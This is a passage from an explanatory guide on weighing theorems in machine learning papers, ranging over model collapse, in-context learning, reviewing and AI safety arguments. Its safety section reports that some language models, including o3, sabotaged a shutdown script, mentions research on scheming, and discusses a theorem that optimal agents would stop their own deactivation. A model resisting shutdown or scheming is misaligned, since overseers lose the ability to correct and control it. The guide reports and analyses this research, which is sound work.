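By generation 100, only 1% of the pile is real, and the error is still limited. But a hundred batches of real measurements would have reduced the error to 0.01, so synthetic batches are a poor substitute. Some researchers call this failure to improve a form of collapse. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues, for instance, proved in 2024 that in a regression model, even a small fixed share of synthetic data can prevent larger datasets from helping.

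*Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, a 2025 position paper by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, has differences like this as a main theme. It counts eight definitions of model collapse in the research, some of which conflict. It judges that several of the best-known scenarios rest on unrealistic conditions, such as deleting all earlier data, and are easy to avoid. Schaeffer had also worked on the accumulation experiments, so this was not a neutral review, though anyone can check the arithmetic behind the central point. A second position paper, *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025), includes the prediction that future models will quickly degrade in its list of prominent claims that other researchers have contested. It argues that published refutations make such disputes easier to follow.

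In 2026 the belief returned as a theorem. Hector Zenil modelled a system that repeatedly retrains on its own output and proved that it degrades if the share of fresh real data goes to zero. A blog post summarising the result, "AI Cannot Self Improve and Math behind PROVES IT!", claimed that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems, was mathematically impossible for language models. *The Problem with "Mathematically Proven" Claims About LLMs*, an essay from the software conference organiser Web Directions, compared the post with Zenil's paper, where he had written that the results "do not prove that all forms of recursive self-improvement collapse". The theorem does not apply if real data keep arriving, or if something outside the model, such as a proof checker or a fixed set of rules, tests the output.

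Zenil's title, which includes "The Singularity Is Not Near Without Symbolic Model Synthesis", probably encouraged the misreading. Web Directions overstates its case slightly in the other direction by saying that nobody is building the closed loop. A developer who collected new web pages without filtering them and discarded older collections would come fairly close to it. The successes in the essay all involve some outside check, such as the rules of Go for a program that learns by playing itself, or unit tests for code.

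Good evidence now supports the narrower claim that repeatedly training on unfiltered model output while discarding real data damages models. Synthetic data need not damage them when developers keep the real data or check what the models generate.

### Learning from a prompt by gradient descent

A language model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Given a few English words with their French translations, for example, it will translate the next word. Researchers call this in-context learning. From late 2022, several groups suggested that the model in effect trains itself on the examples by gradient descent as it reads them.

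The mathematical core is short. Suppose each example is a pair of numbers, x and y, and the task is to find a weight w such that y = wx. Starting from w = 0 with learning rate η, one step of gradient descent on the squared error (halved, for convenience) sets w to η times the sum of xy over the examples. The prediction for a new input q is then

prediction = Σ (ηyᵢ)(xᵢq)

A transformer's attention mechanism also computes a weighted sum over earlier items. If the weight on example i is xᵢq and the quantity it carries forward is ηyᵢ, the two formulas are identical. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and η = 0.1, the sum of xy is 10, so w becomes 1 and the prediction for 3 is 3, while the right answer is 6. A second layer can take a second step, which raises w to 1.5 and the prediction to 4.5.

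Johannes von Oswald and colleagues published this kind of construction in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* and also trained small attention-only transformers on regression problems. The trained models behaved much like gradient descent, and in some cases their weights were almost the same as the construction's. Ekin Akyürek and colleagues had independently proved that transformers can carry out several standard ways of fitting a linear model.

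The theory therefore shows that suitable weights exist, as the universal approximation theorem does for functions. The experiments show that training can find such weights when every training example is a regression problem written out as a prompt. Ordinary language models instead learn to predict text from the web and books. Their attention weights on earlier items are always positive and add up to 1, but the construction needs attention weights that can be negative, for example when x is 1 and q is −3.

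Damai Dai and colleagues extended the claim to ordinary models in the title of their paper, *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context? Language Models Secretly Perform Gradient Descent as Meta-Optimizers*. They compared the changes that prompt examples make inside GPT models of up to 2.7 billion parameters with the changes from training on the same examples, and found them similar in several respects. A reader who saw only the titles of these papers would conclude that researchers had established the mechanism in the models people use.

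Two groups tested this in late 2023. Gilad Deutch and colleagues repeated the similarity measurements and added an untrained model with random weights as a baseline. It got similar scores even though it could not learn from examples, so the scores were not evidence of a shared mechanism. They also noted that when a model reads a prompt, a layer can use only what the layers below it have computed, whereas in ordinary training the update to each layer also depends on the layers above it.

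Lingfeng Shen, Aayush Mishra and Daniel Khashabi compared learning from the prompt with learning by gradient descent in LLaMA-7B, an ordinarily trained model. The two changed the model's output probabilities in different ways, and how well they matched depended on the dataset and the number of examples. They also responded differently to the order of the examples. Order cannot matter in the formula above because it sums over the examples, but shuffling the prompt often changes a language model's answer. This rules out the simple version of the theory, but not versions that train on one example at a time, where the result can depend on order. The researchers concluded that the equivalence was still an open hypothesis.

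Even small transformers trained on regression may not be using gradient descent. Deqing Fu and colleagues reported in 2023 that these models improve from layer to layer faster than gradient descent can, at a rate closer to Newton's method, which also uses the curvature of the loss. Transformers can implement gradient descent, and some small ones learn to do something like it, but it does not follow that a commercial chatbot does so when it reads a prompt.

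### What drops out

In the last two cases, people repeated the conclusion without describing the system it applied to. "Models that learn only from their predecessors' output degrade" became "models trained on AI data collapse", and "a transformer with these weights performs gradient descent" became "transformers perform gradient descent". In the batch normalisation case, people dropped the uncertainty and came to treat a premise as a well-known problem.

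The papers usually included the missing words. Shumailov and colleagues reported the run with 10% real data in the same paper, Zenil listed the exceptions, and Ioffe and Szegedy's "may" is in their conclusion. A short version of a paper has little space for conditions, so a careful reader would check the descriptions of experiments and limitations for phrases that restrict the data, model or time for which the result holds.

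These failures differ from the one in Adam's convergence theorem, whose stated conditions did not imply its conclusion. They also differ from the case of local minima, where later experiments on large networks largely supported the belief.

### How quickly corrections spread

Researchers took more than three years to publish a test of the claim about batch normalisation, and less than a year for the claim about gradient descent in prompts. The main qualification to the model collapse claim was public before the headlines. A quick test did not guarantee that people heard of it. New teaching material still included the explanation of batch normalisation more than eight years after the experiments against it.

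These three cases cannot show how often weak explanations become accepted beliefs. They are well known because the beliefs spread widely and someone later challenged them, so they leave out weak explanations that nobody repeated and those that nobody has tested. Estimating the rate would require tracing what happened to a random sample of explanations from old papers.

Other sciences have larger measurements, although they concern whole findings rather than explanations. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate and estimated that a published failure was associated with an average 14% fall in citations, which grew over time. A study by Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy, summarised in *Pandora's Box*, found that papers that failed to replicate were cited more than those that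 replicated, and that the gap did not close after the failures became public. Only 12% of the later citations of failed papers mentioned the failure. The replications in that study were recent, so it may have been too early to see a slow decline.

Retraction, in which a journal withdraws a paper, has a larger effect. Kühberger, Streit and Scherndl (2022), in *Self-correction in science*, compared over 3,000 retracted papers with a matched group. The retracted papers' average citations fell from about 5 per year before retraction to 2 per year afterwards, while the matched group's rose from 4 to 5. The retracted papers still received about 40% as many citations as the matched papers.

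*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) drew 400 retracted papers at random and found that 212 of them, or 53%, were still being cited a year or more after retraction. The average was 5.6 such citations, but the median was 1, and a single paper received 637 of the 2,210 citations. The researchers could confirm how the citing author used the paper in only 24 cases. None of the 24 mentioned the retraction, and 15 relied on the results.

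A fall in citations would be a poor measure of whether researchers had abandoned the old explanation of batch normalisation, because most authors cite Ioffe and Szegedy for a method that works. Counting citations of the correction would not be much better, since *Bug or Feature²* cites it as a description of extra benefits. Measuring this would require reading a sample of the citing sentences and recording whether each gives the old explanation, the correction or neither.

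Language models may help old errors survive. The same 2026 study searched for 38,422 retracted papers in a large collection of scientific papers that developers use to train language models. It estimated that the collection contains about a third of them, including nearly half of those in health and biology. The study did not test whether models trained on the collection repeat the errors. Developers could use retraction notices to filter out retracted papers, but not explanations that were never retracted, such as internal covariate shift.

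## Decide how much weight to give a theoretical justification

A reader who has checked the claim, the assumptions, the proof and the predictions still has to turn the results into one judgement. A theorem supports a claim only if its proof is right, its assumptions are close enough to the method as run, and its conclusion bears on the claim. All of these must hold at once, so the support is at most a product of probabilities:

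support ≤ P(proof is right) × P(assumptions are close enough, if the proof is right) × P(conclusion bears on the claim, if both hold)

Support here means the probability that the theorem gives a sound reason to believe the claim. The product is only an upper limit because other things can still go wrong, e.g. the bound may be too weak to exclude anything.

Suppose a paper proposes a new optimiser. Its main claim is that the optimiser trains neural networks faster than Adam because it copes better with the noise from small batches. Its theorem bounds the optimiser's error on convex losses, and the noise term is smaller than in the matching bound for Adam. A reader might judge the paper as follows (the numbers are illustrative).

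| Question | Probability | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is the proof right? | 0.8 | It fills ten pages that no outsider seems to have checked |
| Are the assumptions close enough? | 0.3 | Neural networks do not have convex losses, though the result might roughly carry over |
| Does the conclusion bear on the claim? | 0.5 | Adam's real error may be far below its bound, so a smaller bound need not mean a better method |

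The support is then at most 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.12. The probability that the claim is true can be higher, because the paper also has experiments. Suppose the experiments alone would make the reader 70% confident in the claim, and a theorem that supported it would raise this to 95%. The reader's confidence should then be at most 0.12 × 95% + 0.88 × 70% = 73%, so the theorem adds at most three percentage points instead of 25.

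Each probability is conditional on the earlier answers because the answers can depend on one another. Careful authors tend both to get proofs right and to choose realistic assumptions, so multiplying probabilities estimated separately could give too low a figure. But realistic assumptions usually need longer proofs, which leave more room for mistakes, so the figure could also be too high.

The product also helps a reader decide what to check. Verifying the proof in Lean would raise the support only from 0.12 to 0.15, while measurements that made the reader 90% sure that the assumptions hold would raise it to 0.36. The easiest check is whether the conclusion bears on the claim, since that takes only a careful reading of the theorem's statement. A sensible reader does this first and stops if the answer is clearly no.

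Nobody can estimate these probabilities precisely. If a reader's ranges were 0.7–0.9 for the proof, 0.1–0.5 for the assumptions and 0.3–0.7 for the relevance, the product could be from 0.02 to 0.32. The calculation is still useful because even the top of that range is far below the near-certainty that the word "theorem" suggests.

An assumption can be false but close enough to the truth for a theory's predictions to hold. µP assumes infinite width, which no real network has, but once its predictions had succeeded on real networks, a reader should have considered it very likely that the assumption was close enough.

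### What the mere presence of a theorem is worth

Many readers make none of these checks and notice only that a paper has a theorem. By Bayes' rule, noticing this should multiply the odds that the paper's explanation is sound by the share of papers with sound explanations that include a theorem, divided by the share of other papers that do.

Suppose 65% of papers with a sound explanation include a theorem and 60% of the others do. Seeing a theorem then multiplies the odds that the explanation is sound by 0.65 / 0.60, or about 1.08, so a reader who gave it a 50% chance of being sound should raise that to 52%. These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but the two shares should move closer together as AI makes proofs easier to write.

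A theorem deserves much more weight when it comes with evidence. If 20% of papers with sound explanations include a theorem whose assumptions the authors measured, and only 4% of papers without sound explanations do, the factor is 5 and the probability rises from 50% to 83%. Adding a theorem is much easier for authors than adding a measurement that might come out badly.

### What a reviewer can do in an hour

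In an hour, a reviewer can find out whether the proofs in a theory section matter, even though that isn't enough time to check them all. This procedure suits method papers, not papers whose main contribution is the theory.

The reviewer can begin by rereading the paper, skipping the theorem and every sentence in the abstract, introduction and conclusion that depends on it. Those sentences often contain words like "provably", "principled" or "guaranteed". If the evidence for the main claim is as strong as before, the theorem is decorative relative to that claim. If one of the skipped sentences is a promise to users, such as that training cannot diverge, the theorem matters and deserves the remaining review time.

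Next, the reviewer can list the theorem's assumptions and ask the authors to complete the table. The authors have the code and training records, so they can do in minutes what might take an outsider days. NeurIPS and ICML both leave room for this. NeurIPS lets authors reply to each review in up to 10,000 characters and include new results, though they cannot revise the paper at that stage. ICML allows three rounds of 5,000 characters.

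The reviewer can then ask for one prediction. If the made-up optimiser beats Adam because it handles noise better, its lead should shrink as the batches grow, since larger batches have less noise. Bayes' rule shows why the choice of prediction matters. Suppose the assumptions have a 30% chance of being close enough, and the lead would shrink in 90% of cases if they are and 20% if they are not. Seeing it shrink raises the 30% to 66%. If the prediction would come true 80% of the time even when the assumptions are not close enough, as "the method will beat Adam" might, seeing it come true raises the 30% only to 33%.

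If the authors can supply neither the table nor the prediction, the reviewer can suggest labelling the theory section as motivation. The theorem may have led the authors to the method, and readers may find that history useful, but the label makes clear that they shouldn't treat the theorem as evidence for the method. Moving the proof to an appendix also frees space for an ablation in the main text, which NeurIPS limits to nine pages.

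For the made-up paper, the review might read:

> The main claim is that the optimiser trains neural networks faster than Adam because it copes better with noise. The training curves support the claim about speed, but Theorem 1 gives little support to the explanation, because it assumes a convex loss and compares two upper bounds, which need not rank the methods correctly. Could you list each assumption of Theorem 1 next to what the experiments do, and mark it as true by design, measured, unknown or false? Section 3 already states that the networks' losses are not convex, and I do not count that against the paper. If the theorem explains the speed-up, the lead over Adam should shrink as batches grow. Could you test this with runs at three batch sizes? If the lead does shrink, I will raise my soundness score from 2 to 3. If these runs are not feasible, I suggest calling Section 3 "Motivation"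 and deleting "provably faster" from the abstract. I did not check the proof in the appendix.

Both conferences encourage this style. NeurIPS asks reviewers for around three to five questions whose answers could change their opinion, and urges them to state what would raise or lower the score. ICML asks reviewers to explain how possible answers would affect their evaluation. The last sentence of the sample also fits ICML's confidence scale, on which a score of 3 or below means that the reviewer did not carefully check the mathematics.

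Reviewers make mistakes too. In *ReviewScore* (2025), 15 graduate students examined the reviews of 40 ICLR submissions. They judged 15.2% of the claimed weaknesses to be wrong or to rest on a wrong premise about the paper, and they found the answers to 26.4% of the reviewers' questions already in the submissions. If mistakes were independent, a review listing four weaknesses would have about a 48% chance of including at least one mistaken one. A reviewer should therefore quote the exact assumption and search the appendix for it before asking whether it holds.

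Unlike readers of a published paper, reviewers usually can't give the proof to an AI model of their choice. In 2026, NeurIPS let reviewers use only the model it supplied, and only on papers for which it gave permission. ICML assigned each reviewer a policy on language models.

### What conferences ask about assumptions

The main conferences' rules cover whether authors state their assumptions and prove their theorems. No rule in the table directly addresses whether the assumptions hold in the paper's experiments. AAAI and IJCAI are two large conferences covering all of AI.

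| Rule | What it asks about theory | Does it ask whether the assumptions hold in the experiments? |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS checklist, item 3 | Whether the paper gives all assumptions and a complete, correct proof | No |
| NeurIPS checklist, item 2 (limitations) | Strong assumptions, and how robust the results are if they fail | Almost: authors should reflect on how they might fail in practice |
| NeurIPS 2026 guidelines for theory papers | Whether the assumptions are appropriate | No |
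| ICML 2026 instructions | Whether the proofs are correct and rest on reasonable assumptions | No |
| AAAI's *Reproducibility Checklist* | Whether experiments show that the theoretical claims hold | No, it concerns the conclusions |
| IJCAI 2026 checklist (optional) | Whether authors state the assumptions clearly and formally | No |

*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) reprints the full NeurIPS checklist. Under item 3, authors should number their theorems, state or reference every assumption in them, and preferably sketch a proof when the full one is in the supplemental material, which NeurIPS doesn't require reviewers to read.

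*Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) shows what item 3 leaves out. The paper estimates how much structure a network's weights contain by rounding each weight to a few binary digits, then looking for patterns in the first digits of all the weights, then in the second digits, and so on. One result is that this gives a better estimate than keeping a single digit per weight, provided that the digit positions are independent of each other.

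Bakhtiarifard and colleagues correctly answered "Yes" to item 3, since they give proofs and state the independence assumption in the abstract. But independence can fail. Codes with three binary digits run from 000 to 111, and if most weights are near the middle of the range, most codes are 011 or 100. In those codes, the first digit determines the other two. Item 3 does not cover whether trained weights are like this. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues did test the conclusion, though not on trained weights, and the estimate improved as they kept more digits.

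The item on limitations comes closest to the missing question. The examples of strong assumptions in its guidance include independence, noiseless data and approximations that hold only locally. But authors can satisfy the item with a sentence admitting that an assumption may fail, without measuring anything, because the yes-or-no question is only whether the paper discusses its limitations.

NeurIPS's guidance on appropriate assumptions applies to papers submitted as theory. Most method papers go into the general category, whose guidance doesn't mention assumptions. Even for theory papers, reviewers weigh the assumptions against the novelty of the result and the norms of the literature, so an assumption that every earlier paper made can pass even if nobody has tested it.

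ICML's word "reasonable" could cover a check against the experiments, but it could equally mean "usual". Its instructions list removing restrictive assumptions from earlier theory as a form of originality, but they don't mention measuring whether an assumption holds. The 2025 review form included a question about whether reviewers had checked the correctness of any proofs, which the 2026 form omits.

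AAAI's question dates back to at least its 2023 conference, and it still appears in a *Reproducibility Checklist* (2025) attached to a paper from February 2025. The question at least prompts authors to check their experiments, but Adam's false convergence theorem could have passed this check because Kingma and Ba's experiments agreed with it.

Conferences could fill the gap with one more item. For each theorem that a paper uses to justify its method, authors would give every assumption one of the four labels in the sample review. "Unknown" and "false" would be acceptable answers.

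A checkbox would not be enough, as NeurIPS learned from a test of its checklist. In 2024, Goldberg and colleagues offered authors an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, that compared their checklist answers with their papers. It received 234 submissions, and over 70% of the authors who answered a later survey found it useful.

The researchers then had another model rewrite the justifications without changing the papers, and scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions (NeurIPS, 2024). Some of the new justifications described hardware that the paper never mentioned or gave a made-up address for the code. The assistant also read only the first 15,000 words of long papers, so it could have missed proofs in an appendix. An item on assumptions should therefore require a pointer to a plot, log file or other record of the measurement that a reviewer can open.

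### A track for refutations

Reviewers have weeks to judge a paper, but finding and demonstrating a deep flaw can take much longer. In a 2025 NeurIPS position paper on refutations, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that conferences need a way to correct the record afterwards. Journals can attach corrections to a paper or retract it, but most machine learning conferences leave that decision to the authors. Critics instead write blog posts or social media threads, which no independent expert checks.

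Schaeffer and colleagues proposed that conferences set up a "Refutations and Critiques" track. Reviewers would judge whether each submission is rigorous, constructive, important to the field and about the substance of the original paper. The criticised researchers could respond, and the conference would link the critique to the original. Schaeffer and colleagues thought that reforming peer review itself was impractical, since NeurIPS had received over 27,000 submissions that year, roughly a tenfold increase in less than a decade.

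*Privacy for Free*, which won an outstanding paper award at ICML in 2022, claimed that condensing a dataset into a small synthetic one protects the privacy of the people in it. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues replied that one assumption in the proof was stronger than the result. Proving the assumption would already establish the privacy guarantee, so the theorem gave no reason to believe the guarantee held. They also found that the method did not improve privacy over a naive baseline.

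Another example began with a formula in an OpenAI paper from 2020, *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*. A language model can improve its answers by writing n of them and keeping the one that a scoring model rates highest. The paper gave a formula for how far this moves the model from its original behaviour, as measured by the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

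KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Later work showed that this formula gives an upper bound, which can be loose. Suppose a model has only two possible answers, each with probability ½. With n = 4, the better answer is selected with probability 15/16, so the true divergence is 0.46, while the formula gives 0.64. With n = 100, the formula gives 3.6, but the true divergence can never exceed ln 2, or 0.69. Researchers had used the formula to study what happens when a model exploits flaws in its scoring model. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of nobody who had re-examined those studies with the correct values.

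Some papers make claims too vague to refute. Carlini complained in 2020 that InstaHide, a method for hiding training images, was called private without any definition of privacy, so no attack could count as breaking it. A reader of such a paper can't estimate whether a theoretical conclusion is relevant to the claim.

Li (2025), in *A Case for a "Refutations and Critiques" Track in Statistics Journals*, made the same case for statistics by going through the proofs in two published papers. One, by Liu and colleagues, estimates hidden factors behind large datasets of mixed kinds. One of its lemmas argues that if two vectors are both very long, their inner product (the sum of the products of matching entries) must be large too. But the vectors (1000, 0) and (0, 1000) are long and their inner product is 0. The paper's convergence results depend on this lemma. Li still thought its conclusion plausible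 and the method useful in some applications. The error removes the theoretical guarantee but doesn't show that the method fails.

The other paper, by Wang and colleagues (a different group from the one that studied Muon), fits neural networks to noisy data. According to Li, its proof should limit the distance from the fitted network to the true function, but the final bound contains only the distance from the best possible network to the true function. The proof is missing the step that shows the method finds a good network, given that one exists. The same step is missing when people cite the universal approximation theorem to explain training.

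Li's note is one researcher's reading and needs the same checks as any other paper. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that refutations can be wrong, and cited one of *Ensemble Everything Everywhere*, a defence against adversarial attacks. Its critics first claimed that the defence was not robust, then found errors in their own experiments and revised the claim. Schaeffer and colleagues also argued that reviewers are often indifferent to the criticised paper and sometimes have ties to it, in reply to the objection that critical work can already get into the main track, as the 2018 test of batch normalisation did.

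NeurIPS has since adopted part of the idea. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026) announced that the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018, would become an official track at the December 2026 conference. Papers must first pass review at the journal TMLR. The track accepts both successful and failed reproductions, and studies that test claims in new settings. Its list of topics doesn't include errors in proofs, or theorems that don't bear on their papers' claims.

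A critique of a proof could instead go to the main track as a "negative results" paper, a category in the NeurIPS 2026 guidelines. Those papers must contradict a popular belief and matter to many people. The counterexample to Adam's convergence would qualify, but a paper showing that a lesser-known method violates its theorem's convexity assumption would not, because nobody would be surprised. Readers will have to find most violations of that kind themselves.

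### The danger of discounting too much

A reader who has learned these checks may start to penalize authors for disclosing a gap between a theorem's assumptions and the experiments. If two papers have the same theorem and the same gap, the theorem gives both the same support, but the gap is much easier to spot in a paper that states it in the introduction than in one that doesn't mention it.

Suppose reviewers notice every stated gap but only one in five hidden ones, and deduct the same amount for either kind. Hiding a gap then lowers a paper's score, on average, by a fifth as much as stating it. Authors would score better by stating gaps only if the deduction for a hidden gap were more than five times the deduction for a stated one. A better policy is to deduct nothing for stating a gap. Reviewers can still give the theorem less weight, and lower the score only where the paper makes a claim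 that its evidence does not support.

Conferences ask for something like this. The NeurIPS checklist acknowledges that authors may be afraid to be honest about limitations, and promises that reviewers will be told not to penalise them for it. ICML wants authors who are honest about limitations "rewarded rather than punished". CoRL, a robot learning conference, tells reviewers that a frank limitations section is "a sign of a careful paper, not a weakness". These instructions don't show how reviewers behave.

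Applying the same discount to every theorem would do similar damage. If a reader gave every theorem a support of 0.12, papers that measured their assumptions would get no more credit than papers that did not, and authors would have less reason to measure them. Romer feared a similar outcome in economics. The reader should therefore base the discount on the paper's own table of assumptions, using field-wide error rates only as a starting point for anything the reader has not checked.

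## Judge theorems used in AI safety arguments

AI safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, also support claims with theorems. They often have no other way to check those claims, so a theorem may take the place of a test. Benchmarks showed that Adam trains networks well even though its convergence theorem was false, but no benchmark can show whether a system that doesn't exist yet would resist its operators, or whether some future attacker could extract a patient's record from a model.

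Apollo Research studies scheming, in which an AI pursues hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* says it had moved its main effort from evaluating current models to working out whether and how scheming will arise in future ones, because evaluations "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do".

A misapplied safety theorem can reassure developers who ought to worry, or lead them to spend years guarding against the wrong danger. If little of a theorem's support remains after the discount from the previous section, readers should go back to what they would have believed without it. Finding that a theorem about danger doesn't apply to a system is not evidence that the system is safe.

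### Optimal agents and power

Several researchers, including Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell, have argued that highly intelligent agents would tend to seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Others, including Yann LeCun, replied that this projects human instincts onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to clarify the dispute with a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, published at NeurIPS in 2021).

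Their setting is a Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning. It has finitely many states, the agent always knows which state it is in, and each action leads to other states with known probabilities. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A policy is optimal if no other policy collects more reward in the long run.

Suppose a robot can either let its operators switch it off permanently or walk down a corridor and settle in room A, B or C. If it maximizes its average reward over an endless future, it will end up in whichever of these four states has the highest reward. Four different rewards can be assigned to the states in 24 ways, and "off" gets the highest reward in six of them. In the other 18, the optimal robot avoids being switched off.

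In the theorem, "most reward functions" refers to the ways of reassigning a given reward function's rewards among the states. For any reward function, at least as many reassignments favour the first action as favour the second, provided that a symmetry condition holds. The options that follow the second action must match, state for state, some or all of the options that follow the first. In the example, "off" matches room A. Whenever "off" has the highest reward, swapping its reward with A's makes it optimal to stay on, so "off" can never be optimal under a majority of reassignments.

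The symmetry condition is demanding when the agent cares about when rewards arrive, because the routes have to match as well as the destinations. Turner and colleagues call these symmetries "hard-to-satisfy". A robot that cares only about the next step compares "off" with the corridor, and each has the higher reward in half of the reassignments. The paper's shutdown result applies to agents that maximise average reward, where only the states an agent can stay in matter. It covers many environments, because shutdown is usually one state among many. In Pac-Man, for example, the player can reach thousands of long-run outcomes by avoiding the ghosts.

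"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines power as the average, over many reward functions, of the best reward the agent can obtain from a state onwards. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the power of "off" is 1/2. In the corridor, where the agent can choose among three rewards, it is 3/4, the average of the highest of three such numbers.

Turner and colleagues considered designers who plan to deactivate an agent if it misbehaves, and concluded, "Average-optimal agents would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible." This is correct for optimal agents with most reward functions, but applying it to a real system takes two further steps.

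The first step in the argument goes from a claim about "most reward functions" to a claim about the one a system actually has. The theorem counts every reassignment equally, but designers don't choose rewards at random. They could pick one of the six that favour "off", though that robot would always switch itself off and be useless. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but replied that one without bad incentives may be hard to find.

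The count also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. If the robot had three ways of being off, each with its own reward, it would choose "off" half the time. The same theorem implies that such a robot tends not to stay for ever at any particular spot, such as the centre of a room. That is not alarming, but shutdown differs because the robot cannot leave it.

The second step is from optimal policies to trained ones. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that learned policies, even superhuman ones, are rarely optimal, and that most real tasks are only partly observable. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's doctoral thesis, extends part of the result to nearly optimal policies. If a policy always comes within ε of the best total reward and the discount is γ, its power in any state is within ε(1 − γ)/γ of the optimal value. With γ = 0.99, total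 reward in the robot example can be at most 100. A robot that always comes within 5 of the best total reward still has power of at least 0.70 in the corridor, against 0.50 when off. A follow-up by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli replaced optimality with a weaker condition, roughly that changing an agent's parameters can redirect it towards many different outcomes.

However, a trained system might not pursue its reward function at all, in which case it doesn't matter how close to optimal it is. In a 2022 essay, "Reward Is Not the Optimization Target", Turner argued that reward strengthens whatever computations preceded it, so a trained agent may acquire habits and goals that have little to do with reward itself. In a 2024 essay, "Many Arguments for AI X-Risk Are Wrong", Turner criticised inferring what trained systems will want from what would maximise their reward. The proof is still valid, but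 Turner, its lead author, doesn't treat it as a forecast about trained systems.

Researchers can now test shutdown behaviour directly in some cases. In 2025 Palisade Research reported that several language models, including OpenAI's o3, sometimes sabotaged a script that would have shut them down before they finished a set of maths problems. These results are better evidence about trained models than the theorem is. They don't confirm the theorem's explanation, because training that rewards finished tasks could produce the same behaviour in a model that never compares its future options.

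### The claim that nobody can learn human-like AI

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues used another theorem to argue that human-level AI is not coming soon. They objected to companies' claims that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, and concluded that any system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind.

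The theorem is about an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to learn human-like behaviour from examples. Each example pairs a situation with something a person did in it. Ingenia has to find a program of limited length that behaves suitably a little more often than chance, and needs to succeed only with modest probability. The data contain no errors, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented.

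The proof works by contradiction:

1. Assume that an efficient method M solves Ingenia's problem.
2. Take a problem that Shuichi Hirahara proved intractable in 2022. Here a computer supplies examples of inputs with yes-or-no answers, and a guarantee that one of two things is true. Either a short program predicts every answer, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to find out which.
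3. Run M on these examples several times, and test the resulting programs on fresh ones.
4. If the best program beats chance, report that a perfect program exists. Otherwise report that none does.

This procedure would solve Hirahara's problem efficiently, which is impossible under the usual assumptions about computation, so M cannot exist.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) finds the error in the third step. Van Rooij and colleagues describe the data as a record of what people do, but then run the learning method M on data that may have nothing to do with people. A method could learn well from human behaviour and fail on Hirahara's examples without any contradiction. The proof works if M has to learn from every source of data that a computer can sample efficiently, but then it shows only that some patterns are easy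 to compute and hard to learn, which researchers have known since the 1980s.

Guerzhoy tested the proof by replacing human behaviour with the labels of ImageNet photographs. Every step stays the same, so the proof would also show that nobody can learn to classify ImageNet, which programs have done successfully since 2012, or to tell bright images from dark ones. Authors who cite the no free lunch theorem too broadly make a similar mistake when they treat a fact about all possible problems as a fact about one of them.

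Van Rooij and colleagues also argued that their result must understate the real difficulty, because they had made Ingenia's task easier than an engineer's. The task is easier in some respects, such as the perfect data, but the proof also requires success on every source of data, which no real engineer needs. Guerzhoy points out that a problem made easier in some ways and harder in others does not give a lower limit on the real difficulty.

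One answer is that the proof allows only data that an efficient process can generate, as human behaviour might be, rather than arbitrary data. Guerzhoy replied that this restriction excludes too little. An English sentence and its encrypted version both come from efficient processes, but only the sentence is predictable to somebody without the key. Another possible repair is to argue that parts of human behaviour may be impossible to learn because people can follow algorithms with unpredictable results. But people usually need pen and paper to do this, and the data could include the written steps. Anyone attempting this repair would also have to show that the unlearnable parts matter.

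Van Rooij and colleagues wrote that existing systems fail even Ingenia's low standard, but a rough calculation suggests otherwise. Suppose there are a million possible replies to a message and a thousand of them are suitable. A random reply is suitable 0.1% of the time, so a chatbot that answers suitably one time in ten beats chance by almost ten percentage points. Current chatbots do far better than that on ordinary questions. The theorem is about how the difficulty grows as situations become more complex, so this doesn't contradict it. For the same reason, the theorem doesn't specify how complex situations must be before systems start to fail, and it cannot support a statement about the next few decades.

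Guerzhoy's paper appeared in 2026 in the same journal as the original. Guerzhoy leaves open whether human-level AI is learnable and says that nobody has proved AGI inevitable either. In a later article for psychologists, van Rooij and Guest again called AI systems decoys that cannot realistically approximate human cognition.

### An audit of a privacy guarantee

Models can memorise their training data, so a hospital that trains one on patients' records risks exposing them. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee against this. A training procedure has it, with parameters ε and δ, if for any two datasets that differ in one person's record, and any outcome,

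P(outcome with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without it) + δ

With a small ε and a tiny δ, training is about equally likely to produce any given model whether or not the data includes a particular person's record. Developers usually achieve this by limiting how much any one example can change the model at each training step and then adding random noise. The proof gives ε as a function of the noise, the limit and the number of steps.

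A benchmark cannot check this guarantee, because a program that adds too little noise still produces a working model, and probably a more accurate one. But the guarantee covers every possible outcome, so a single outcome that breaks the inequality refutes it. Suppose the outcome is that an attacker who examines the model guesses that the record was there. The inequality then limits how often this guess is made correctly (the true positive rate) relative to how often it is made wrongly (the false positive rate).

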